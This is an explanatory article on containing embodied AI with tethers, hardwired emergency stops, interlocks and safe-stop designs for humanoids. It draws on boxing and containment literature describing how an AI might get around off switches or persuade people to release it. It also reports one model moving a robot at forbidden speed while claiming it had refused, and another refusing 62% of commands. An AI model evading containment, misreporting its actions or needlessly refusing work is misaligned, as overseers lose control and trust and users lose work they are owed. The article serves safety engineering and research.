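# Physical tethers, off-board computing and hardware interlocks as ways to contain embodied AI

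## What does it mean to contain a robot by separating its AI from its motors?

Containing a robot by separating its AI from its motors means limiting what the machine can do from outside the AI, so that safety depends less on the AI's judgement. An embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a car or a drone. To move anything, it needs actuators, which are parts that produce motion or force, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. It also needs power to drive them, a body that holds them together and, in many designs, a network link to computers elsewhere. People can cut or limit each of these without changing the AI.

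Factories have worked this way for decades, with fences, switches and bolts around machines that repeat one program. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. Most robots at work today are still single-purpose machines. Humanoids are far fewer, but their numbers are growing fast. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and about 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. The newest humanoids take an instruction in ordinary language and work out the motions themselves, so nobody can list their movements in advance.

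### One command, from camera to motor

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson note that robots of this sort stack several layers that turn physical stimuli into internal representations and then into actions. One example is Helix 02, the control software that the company Figure built for its humanoids. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* includes the sample instruction "Carry the bowls to the counter", which passes through the layers roughly as follows.

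1. Sensors: cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and gauges in the joints supply data on the room and on the robot's own posture.
2. Planning model: a slow reasoning layer interprets the scene and the words, and outputs a goal for the next stretch of movement.
3. Vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that turns camera images and instructions into motion commands: a faster layer converts the goal and the sensor data into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. (Figure uses the term VLA for the whole stack.)
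4. Motion controller: a small neural network handles balance and contact, and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second.
5. Motor drive: power electronics turn each command into current through a motor.
6. Power supply: a battery provides the current.

The fourth step used to be ordinary software. Figure's learned controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so in this robot neural networks run all the way from the camera image to the actuator command. An engineer who wants a limit outside every learned component has to put it in the drives, the power supply or the body, or add a separate device between the networks and the hardware.

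A tether is a cable, rail or mounting that physically limits where a robot's body can go, or that supplies the robot's power or data. The bolts under a factory arm are a tether in this sense, and they hold the arm in place regardless of the commands it receives.

A power cutoff disconnects the motors from their power supply. The AI and the robot's other computers can keep running, but their commands no longer make the motors produce force. The best-known form is the emergency stop, which a person uses to halt a machine, overriding its other functions.

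Off-board computing runs some or all of a robot's AI on computers outside its body, so the robot can be contained by cutting the link to them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system in which the larger part of the VLA ran in the cloud and answered in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller decoder on the robot turned the answers into motion, and the full path from observation to motion command took about 250 milliseconds. Cutting the link disconnects the robot from the larger part of the VLA. How soon the robot then stops depends on what remains on board, and designers have good commercial reasons to keep more there. The design in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) leaves the planning in the cloud, but the on-robot part works from the latest planning output it has received and never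 waits for more. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a version of Google's newer VLA that runs on the robot without any network, which leaves no link to cut.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine's software should not cross. Unlike with a tether, the motors can still carry the machine over the line. The limit is a rule in the middle of the control chain, and it works only while the machine has a correct position and the software follows the rule. Factory engineers draw a related distinction for robot arms. The technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) distinguishes the maximum space an arm can move through from the smaller restricted space to which limiting devices confine it.

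### Protection against faults and containment of an untrusted AI

Engineers built most of these controls to deal with faults. OSHA attributes collisions with robots to unexpected movements, component malfunctions and unexpected program changes. A broken encoder or a worn cable can do great damage, but it does not respond to the safety device next to it. Engineers can therefore set a limit on the rate of dangerous failures, which makes sense for parts that wear out. They call a device safety-rated when they have designed and assessed it to a functional-safety standard with such a limit.

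Containing an AI differs from protecting against faults because the AI may have aims that its owners do not trust, and it may choose actions because they get around a limit. Nobody can work out from tests on switches how often a control would fail against such an AI. A control built against faults may still hold, and a thick enough bolt certainly will, but its safety rating is not evidence of that.

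Much of the present risk is that a robot will do harm even though its parts work and its AI has no hostile aim. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading AI models controlling robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions were harmful from the start, and others became harmful partway through, as when a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. In one task, a written note in the scene told the robot to put a power bank in water. Harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, although these include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. No part had malfunctioned, and a hostile aim isn't needed to explain the result. Conventional robot safety methods would have missed this because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they cover only hazards that an engineer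 can specify in advance. Checking the arm's path for collisions, for example, would not necessarily stop it from dropping the phone in the water.

The proposed remedy is a set of software gates, in which a separate AI model reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step before it happens. With the gates in place, four of the six models caused no harm in 13 tasks on the physical robot, which is an improvement. But the reviewer is also a learned model, and it judges camera images. It makes mistakes less likely but does not limit what the motors can do if both models are wrong.

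Ordinary errors also add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. Regulation does not yet adequately address either problem. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from embodied AI, in which they include accidents, malicious use and mass surveillance.

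### Where the idea of boxing an AI comes from

People wanted to contain AI with uncertain aims before capable robots existed, and they began with AI that had no body. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found even that hard to control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the standard treatment of the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) starts from an AI with a sensor, a processor and an actuator. "Boxing" restricts what comes in through the sensor and what goes out through the actuator. Physical boxing includes removing robotic arms and similar devices, and perhaps adding a metal cage to block radio signals. Bostrom thought the method simple and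 useful, but he worried about overlooked gaps and a false sense of security. He also expected some developers to resent the loss of function.

Physical boxing was meant to keep an AI from controlling things like a robot arm, but the owner of an embodied AI gives it an arm on purpose. Containing it therefore means limiting what the arm can do, rather than isolating the computer.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treat confining an AI as an engineering problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) They define containment as preventing the AI from tampering with its environment without authorization, while keeping researchers' observations of it trustworthy. They warn against assuming that an off switch, which reassures many people, will always be enough, because an AI that understands its situation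 could find ways around it. They also doubt that physically disconnecting a computer from networks, known as an air gap, is enough, because it does not protect the test hardware from modification and developers may create unintended connections to solve a technical problem. They therefore propose several overlapping barriers, so that a single flaw would not defeat the containment. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) states explicitly that containment is a tool for testing AI safely and not a long-term solution.

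Another objection, from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), is mathematical. The paper counts a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks its actions when they would harm people and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that can decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm someone. If this procedure existed, it could check a program that first runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then does something harmful. The combined program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this for every program, so the procedure cannot exist.

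The proof is sound, but it applies only to controllers that have to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. It does not apply to a bolt through a robot arm's base plate, because the bolt keeps the arm in one place whatever program is running. The bolt also prevents the arm from doing harmless work elsewhere.

### Five tests, and a bolted arm

Five questions help in comparing controls as different as a bolt and a line on a map.

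- Independence: does the control work whatever the AI does?
- Speed: does it act in time?
- Safe result: is the state it leaves a safe one?
- Coverage: which routes to action stay open?
- Persistence: will people leave the control in place?

For example, a planning model and a VLA might control an electric arm bolted to a factory floor inside a fence. The fence's only gate has an interlock, a device that prevents hazardous motion unless a condition is met. Here, the condition is that the gate is closed, so opening it cuts power to the motors.

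The bolts and the fence work independently of the AI, provided that the arm can't break them or reach their fastenings. The interlock does too if its switch acts directly on the motor power. If the switch only sends a message to the computer that runs the AI, the stop depends on the system it is meant to stop. Some current robots have a safety feature with that weakness. According to Parada, Google's planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. This is useful, but it only works if the model detects the person. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that a similar feature in an earlier model "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and treats such features as one layer among several. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including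 a physical emergency brake.

How quickly a robot must stop depends partly on how far away its fence is. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so if the arm takes half a second to stop, the gate must be at least 0.8 metres outside its reach. A hardwired switch can act quickly enough for this. Zhu and colleagues found that a general-purpose AI model took about 20 seconds for each safety check, and they switched to faster models because a single task needed ten or more checks. A 20-second check before a movement starts only delays the work, but it is too slow to protect someone who has already come through the gate.

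A stop should leave the robot in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing harm. An electric arm with brakes that clamp when the power goes can usually reach such a state. OSHA regards electric robots as safer and quicker to stop in an emergency than pneumatic or hydraulic ones. In a hydraulic machine, a loss of pressure can drop the arm on a worker. In any design, springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders may hold dangerous energy, and a gripper that opens when it loses power drops whatever it was holding. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore wants automation teams to define in advance the approved exit states for a robot that loses its authorization to act.

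The arrangement's main weakness is that it doesn't cover every hazard. The fence protects only people outside it. In one accident from an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee between itself and the guardrail. Parts can also fly out of a failed gripper, and anything within the arm's reach is exposed to the kind of error that put the phone in the water. The AI may also be able to act without the motors. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that the model can call Google Search, or any other function a developer defines, besides handing movements to a VLA. A planner of this type would still have those functions when the gate is open and the motors have no power.

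Whether the containment lasts depends on the people around the cell. Nobody has much to gain from unbolting the arm, but people do have a reason to bypass an interlock that halts production every time someone clears a jam. In machine safety, making such a device ineffective is called defeating it. The literature on boxing contains the same worry about software. Bostrom expected impatient developers to undermine automatic shutdown triggers that kept interrupting their work, and Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that researchers would break something security-critical to get past an awkward limitation. An AI that can talk might also persuade whoever has the key to the gate to open it. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists two challenges for any box: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out.

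## How does a hardwired power cutoff work, and how reliable is it?

On 25 January 1979, a robot arm struck Robert Williams, 25, in the head and killed him at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. It was the first recorded case of a robot killing a person. The one-ton machine fetched parts from storage. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, it had begun to run slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get the parts himself. His family sued, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms and sounded no warning. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, a jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries.

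A fence with a switch on its gate would probably have saved him. By 1986 the United States had a national safety standard for industrial robots, ANSI/RIA R15.06, and OSHA (1987) offered it to its inspectors as guidance. OSHA's current guidance, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, lists the usual safeguards: fixed fences, gates with interlocks, and sensors that detect a person's presence. One common sensor is the light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening.

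Fences don't protect people who have to work inside them. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing or maintenance rather than normal operation. In one case, a maintenance worker was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. For repairs, workers can prevent this with lockout, which means isolating the machine from its energy sources and locking it in that state. For other work close to the robot, the robot needs a quick power cutoff.

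### An emergency stop, step by step

A standard emergency-stop circuit described by Siemens works in the following order.

1. Button: a person presses it, and the push forces two separate electrical contacts apart. The link is rigid, so the force of the hand separates the contacts even if they have begun to stick.
2. Two channels: each contact sits in its own circuit. If a fault keeps one circuit closed, the other still opens.
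3. Safety relay: this device monitors both circuits and switches off its outputs when either one opens.
4. Contactors: the outputs control two heavy-duty switches, one after the other in the motor's supply line. Each needs current to stay closed, so each opens when the relay's output goes off. One open contactor is enough to cut the power.
5. Motors and brakes: without power, the motors produce no torque. On most electric arms, springs then clamp the brakes, which need current to stay open.
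6. Restart: before the machine can start again, the relay checks that both button contacts have closed and that both contactors really did open. If a contactor has welded shut, the robot stays off until someone repairs it.

The AI has no part in any of the six steps. Most faults in this circuit stop the robot. A cut wire or a dead relay, for example, has the same effect as pressing the button.

Cutting power isn't always harmless. A humanoid may drop what it is holding. It may also fall, which is why *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) concludes that a humanoid can't be stopped simply by cutting its power. The button also works only if someone notices the problem and can reach the button. Pollen Robotics' *Safety guidelines* for its Reachy robot tell users to keep someone ready at the button at all times, which is practical in a laboratory but much less so in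 a warehouse with 200 robots.

### Three ways to stop

Cutting the power immediately is the simplest way to stop a motor, but not always the best. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

- Category 0: the circuit removes power immediately, and the machine coasts or its brakes halt it.
- Category 1: the motors brake the machine under power, and the circuit removes the power once it has stopped.
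- Category 2: the motors brake the machine under power, and the power stays on to hold it in place.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1. A category 1 stop is often gentler on a heavy arm and can be shorter, because the motors help brake. But something has to control the motors during the stop, so one of the designs in *Safety application examples* monitors whether the drive has come to rest within a set time.

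If the owners do not trust the AI, it matters which component does this braking. If the motor drive controls the deceleration, the AI loses control as soon as the stop begins. In a robot such as Helix 02, where a neural network sends the actuator commands, a designer could instead leave the braking to the network. The network would then keep control for a fraction of a second, and only the time limit would end it.

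Many modern machines cut torque without opening a contactor. A motor drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precisely timed pattern. A function called safe torque off blocks those switching signals, so the motor cannot produce torque even though the drive is still connected to the supply. It works quickly, causes no wear on contacts, and leaves the robot's computers on. Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so a spinning motor coasts, and an arm under load drops unless a brake holds it. It also does not isolate the machine electrically, so repair crews still need lockout.

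### Gates and enabling switches

A gate interlock uses much the same circuit, with a switch on the gate in place of the button. Engineers call this a protective stop because a device triggers it, so nobody has to notice the danger. Some gates also stay locked until the machine has stopped. The protection depends on how well the perimeter is guarded. In another of OSHA's cases, a worker walked into the robot's space without triggering a stop and was pinned between the back of the arm and a post. OSHA lists inadequate perimeter guarding as a possible cause.

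Programmers often have to stand beside a robot while its power is on. They hold a portable control unit with an enabling switch. ABB's manual for one of its large industrial arms defines this as a switch that allows hazardous functions in only one position and does not itself start them. The switch usually has three positions, and the robot can move only while the person holds it in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA adds a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second for this kind of work. In one case, a robot moved unexpectedly and struck the person programming it, and OSHA lists the lack of an enabling switch as one possible cause.

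The enabling switch is attractive for containing an AI because the robot is off by default and a person has to keep permitting it to move. But it requires one attentive person per robot, which removes most of the reason for having an autonomous machine. It makes more sense for testing a new model than for daily work.

### How often the cutoff fails

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a machine's controls into five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists each level's range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could prevent the stop from working when someone needs it, but a fault that halts the robot for no reason does not count. The last column below converts the rates into years of continuous running.

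| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the level by asking how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, which needs level e because its blade can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it all day and it drops too fast to avoid.

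These low rates still add up to many failures across a large fleet. If 100,000 robots ran continuously, they would run for 876 million robot-hours a year. With stops that fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between levels d and e, the fleet would have about 88 dangerous failures a year. At the worst rate that level c allows, it would have about 2,600. Few of these failures would injure anyone, because a broken stop does harm only if somebody needs it before an inspection finds the fault. Regularly testing the buttons is an inexpensive way to shorten that period.

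Some real circuits fail less often than this. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, break down the failure rate of a reference emergency stop from Siemens that uses a programmable safety controller. The button contributes 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the controller with its input and output modules 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two contactors, the switches that cut the power, 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, or about six failures a year in the same fleet. The controller and its modules account for roughly two-thirds of that total, and the contactors for about a fifth.

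The precision is somewhat misleading. For the same hardware, a parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives the contactors a figure of 7.3 × 10⁻⁹, five times higher, which raises the total to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The rates come from models of how parts wear out, with assumptions about use and shared causes of failure, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

The reliability of a cutoff also depends on how many separate parts must work to stop the robot. Hauke and colleagues describe an emergency stop for a large machine in which three different drives could injure a person standing at one spot. The reliability calculation has to include the button, the logic and all three drives, because a failure in any of them could leave a dangerous drive running. A humanoid can have more than 40 joints. If each joint had its own torque cutoff, every cutoff would need to be far more reliable than a single pair of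 contactors upstream of them all for the same overall reliability.

### Why the rates leave out interference

Two channels are much better than one because they seldom fail together. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being broken at a given moment, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are broken is one in a million. Engineers also allow for causes that affect both channels, such as heat or a bad batch of parts. Ding and colleagues describe a conservative assumption that 10% of failures affect both channels at once. Under that assumption, the chance of losing both is about one in 10,000, almost all of it from shared causes.

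Deliberate interference is a shared cause of failure, because someone who wants the robot to keep running will disable both channels. ISO 13849-1 requires measures against software errors and other systematic faults in addition to the hourly failure rate, but these also address only mistakes. A stop rated at level e may therefore be very hard or quite easy to interfere with.

The design of the stop affects how easily an AI could interfere with it. A simple safety relay has no program to change and no network connection, so an AI could get at it only through the robot's body or through a person. A programmable safety controller has software and settings, and often a network connection, so there are more ways in. Both can reach level e, so for protection against faults the choice depends on cost and convenience, but the relay is better for containing an AI. Where owners do use a programmable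 controller, OSHA suggests monitoring the checksums of its safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from the settings, and a change in it shows that they have been altered since the last inspection. The newest robot standard also has cybersecurity requirements.

### Stopping distance and the position of the guard

A cutoff that works perfectly still leaves the robot moving for a while. If the robot travels at speed v, the stop takes effect after a delay τ and the robot then slows at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

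d = vτ + v²/2a

A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, travels 0.15 metres before it begins to slow and 0.375 metres while braking, or about 0.53 metres in all. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 3 metres a second the total is 1.8 metres, and at the 250 millimetres a second that OSHA recommends for programming it is less than 4 centimetres. Limiting the speed therefore protects someone standing next to a robot more than a faster relay would. If a person needs one second to notice the danger and press a button, the total at 1.5 metres a second rises from 0.53 metres to about 2 metres.

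The formula assumes steady braking. A real arm takes longer to stop when it is stretched out or carrying a heavy load, and its brakes wear. OSHA therefore wants employers to keep checking a robot's stopping performance and whether its safety distances are still adequate.

ISO 13855 turns the stopping time into a position for the guard. Ding and colleagues give the rule as

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the hazard and the place where the sensor detects a person. K is the speed at which the person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far someone can reach through the sensor before it reacts. For a light curtain, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If a curtain reliably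 detects objects as small as 30 millimetres across and the machine stops 0.15 seconds after detection, the minimum distance for a reaching hand is (2,000 × 0.15) + 8 × (30 − 14) = 428 millimetres.

A humanoid needs much more room. Ding and colleagues built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the safety controller and a wireless link typically add less than 100 milliseconds, and the robot takes between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a balanced halt. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. A walking person covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell. If the wireless message took the full 192 milliseconds allowed before a watchdog timer triggers a stop for a missing signal, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. Because the robot can also walk towards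 the person, Ding and colleagues limit its route and speed. They do not claim that the resulting distance is certified.

### What the 2025 robot standard changed

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, got a new edition in February 2025, its first since 2011. The European Union listed it as a harmonised standard in September 2026, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the safety requirements the standard covers. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part of the old edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20.

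Stopping functions on industrial robots no longer share a single rating. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the old edition of the standard required level d, with a redundant design, for safety functions in general. The new edition gives each function a default level, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for protective stops and enabling switches but only c for the emergency stop. A new class of very weak robots usually needs only b.

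There is also a new required function, the normal stop, for ordinary occasions such as the end of a shift. It must halt the machine safely, for example without dropping the load. IBF Solutions says one purpose is to reduce the use of the emergency stop as a convenient off switch. *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition, has separate clauses for normal, operational and emergency stops.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* notes that a redundant, two-channel design is no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough, and asks whether this will lead to robots with single-channel safety circuits. Such a circuit could meet the required rate, but it would have no second channel to reveal that the first had failed.

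The emergency stop has a lower default level than a gate switch because the gate protects people every time they walk in, while the emergency stop is a backup. Hauke and colleagues call it a complementary measure, meant to take effect when the other safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them. This ordering makes sense for an ordinary industrial robot. It fits less well for containing an AI, which may do something harmful that no gate or light curtain was there to detect, leaving only the button to stop it. An owner with that worry should specify level e. A Siemens manual includes emergency-stop circuits for both level c and level e, and a safety relay is sufficient for either.

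### Stops that the AI triggers

When a person comes too close to a robot, Gemini Robotics ER 2 runs a function that stops the robot, which Parada calls a safety tool call. The steps after the call may be as reliable as any other stop, but the call itself depends on a camera and a neural network. Hansen and Xu report that the model also resumes work by itself once the area is clear.

Google DeepMind's statement that such a feature is not safety-rated dates from the earlier 1.5 models, but the company's position has not changed. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the new version, tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

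*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured how well language models follow stop rules. Four models each directed a humanoid under five explicit rules, including to stop if a person came within half a metre and to stay below 30% speed if a person was within one metre. Each model went through scripted sessions of 100 commands with simulated sensor readings, and some commands pressed it to ignore the rules. Over five sessions with the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the small open model qwen3:8b 156 times. In one case, GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at the forbidden speed with a person 0.6 metres away, while replying that it had rejected the command. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, and the robot became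 unresponsive.

All four models are small and well behind the current ones, so the counts are weak evidence of what a robot would do today. But the gap to a safety rating is so wide that better models may not close it soon. When Bajrami and colleagues trimmed the conversation history, the two best models each broke one rule in 500 commands. At one command a minute, that is about 0.12 violations an hour, whereas level d, the default for a protective stop, allows at most 0.000001. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the script was full of dangerous moments that a normal working day would not have, but the difference is a factor of more than 100,000.

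Proving that a model had closed the gap would be difficult. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, an engineer needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. That is equivalent to running 342 robots day and night for a year in realistic conditions. The count arguably starts again with each new version of the model. Contactors are easier to test because their makers can switch a sample on and off until it wears out.

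The models were also slow. The three that ran in the cloud took a median of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to process a command, and the fastest local set-up took 1.26 seconds. In the stopping example above, raising the delay from 0.1 to 1.26 seconds increases the stopping distance from 0.53 to about 2.3 metres, and a 5.9-second delay increases it to more than 9 metres. Hansen and Xu describe the newer Gemini model as having sub-second latency, but a full second's delay would still mean a stopping distance of almost 1.9 metres. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple on-board monitors should handle anything urgent.

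Restarting needs as much care as stopping. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a person has to acknowledge every stop by hand before the robot can move again, whereas the Gemini model resumes by itself when it assesses the area as clear. Standards permit automatic restarts in some set-ups where people and robots share a space, but only if a safety-rated sensor confirms that the person has gone. In one OSHA accident case, a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

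AI-triggered stops can still be useful, because a model that understands the scene might detect hazards that a light curtain cannot, such as a robot about to hand someone a knife blade first. Fraunhofer's PROTECT project combines AI-based and rule-based methods to detect people and slow a robot down when they come near, though it acknowledges that certifying the AI components is hard. The sensible way to connect such a model is as an additional input to the safety relay, so that it can trigger a stop but cannot prevent or cancel one. Its mistakes can then interrupt work but don't weaken the other safeguards. The lost time can be considerable. In a simulated version of Bajrami and colleagues' test, a larger open model avoided breaking any rules by refusing 62% of its commands outright.

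## Is a walking robot safe when its power is cut?

A walking robot is usually not safe when its power is cut. A factory arm holds still when its brakes clamp, but a robot on two legs stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Aaron Prather, who chairs a group studying humanoids at the engineering body IEEE, told MIT Technology Review that the red stop button used on other robots therefore doesn't work for a humanoid. Pressing it would probably make the robot fall, which may be the greater danger. The same article reports that Digit, the humanoid that Agility Robotics makes for warehouses and factories, was moving boxes at a trade show when it suddenly collapsed face first onto the concrete floor and dropped its container.

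### Why a humanoid falls

An object stands by itself if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A table meets this condition easily, but a humanoid has a high centre of mass and small feet, and for part of each stride its centre of mass isn't above either foot. Its controller keeps it upright through what engineers call active balance, measuring the tilt of the body and the angles of the joints, adjusting the torque at the ankles, and placing the next foot where it will stop the fall.

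The simplest model is an upside-down pendulum, with all the mass at height h on top of a stiff, weightless leg. If the leg leans by a small angle θ, gravity makes the lean accelerate:

θ″ = (g/h) θ

The lean then grows exponentially with a time constant of √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 0.9 metres, the time constant is about 0.3 seconds, so the lean is soon almost tripling every 0.3 seconds. A robot that starts at rest reaches the floor in about 1.6 seconds from a lean of one degree, and in 1.1 seconds from five degrees. A real body topples slightly more slowly because its mass is spread out, but a bystander still has little time to react.

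If a 70 kg robot falls with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy of the fall is mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules, roughly what a 10 kg weight has after falling 6 metres. The actual figure is slightly lower because the centre of mass ends up some way above the floor. The IEEE group's report, Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), gives an average of 66 kg and 163 centimetres for current models, almost all with hard shells, and warns that a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person.

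A moving robot is harder to stop. In the pendulum model, a robot travelling at speed v can come to rest only if it puts a foot v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 metre a second, that is 30 centimetres. If its toes reach only 15 centimetres ahead, it can stop without another step only if it is moving slower than about 0.5 metres a second. Above that speed it has to take a step, which requires power, sensors and a working controller.

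### Alternatives to an immediate cutoff

Designers have several other ways to stop a humanoid, and most of them need part of the robot to keep working.

| Response | What must keep working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still on both feet | Tilt and joint sensors, balance controller, leg motors and battery, for the whole stop | A push or a later fault can still topple the robot |
| Kneel, sit or go down on all fours, then cut the power | The same parts, for a few seconds | Needs time and clear floor |
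| Lock the joints with fail-safe brakes | Only the springs in the brakes | The locked pose may topple |
| Fall away from people | Balance parts, plus sensors that locate people | People may be on every side |
| Keep people out with a barrier | Nothing on the robot | The robot can't work among people |
| Keep people clear using sensors | Person detection, plus whichever stop it triggers | The sensors may miss someone |

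Standing still is a suitable response to a short interruption. Prather and Keller suggest that a robot near a person should keep both feet on the ground and hold a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed.

A controlled descent gives a more lasting result. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company's robot gets a set time to reach a safe state. It might drop whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before shutting off. This is a category 1 stop. Even at 1 kilowatt for two seconds, it would use only about half a watt-hour, so a small reserve battery could power the descent if the main one failed.

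Fail-safe brakes are attractive for containing an AI because they work without a computer. But Prather and Keller point out that engineers must generally assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable, unlike a fixed arm's. A robot that locks in mid-stride falls like a pole. If its mass is spread evenly over 1.8 metres of height, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, and it can strike someone a full body length away. With loose joints, it would tend to fold and land closer to its feet. Brakes are more useful once the robot has knelt. Some motor drives can also short-circuit the motor windings, which makes the joints resist movement and could slow a collapse without outside power, but does not keep the robot balanced.

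The remaining option is to keep people at a distance from the robot. Prather and Keller describe, for example, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction of travel. The robot would stop stepping if anyone entered it. A robot that kneels needs more room, because the person can keep walking while it descends. If detection and descent take two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time. With the 1.63-metre height of an average humanoid added, the sensors must detect the person about 4.8 metres away. They can't do this around a blind corner, so the robot would have to approach corners slowly or stay far enough from them. Airbags, soft surfaces and a low centre of mass can reduce the harm if the robot falls anyway.

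### Agility's kneeling robot

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. Cutting the power when a signal disappears is a sensible precaution on a fixed arm, but it created a new hazard on Digit.

Engineers then added an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, to intervene after a software bug or a bad decision. They also added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to rest under control if communication fails. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every robot in the field behind barriers.

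In 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. She explained that the approach used for wheeled warehouse robots doesn't carry over to humanoids, because those robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things (Tech Briefs, 2025).

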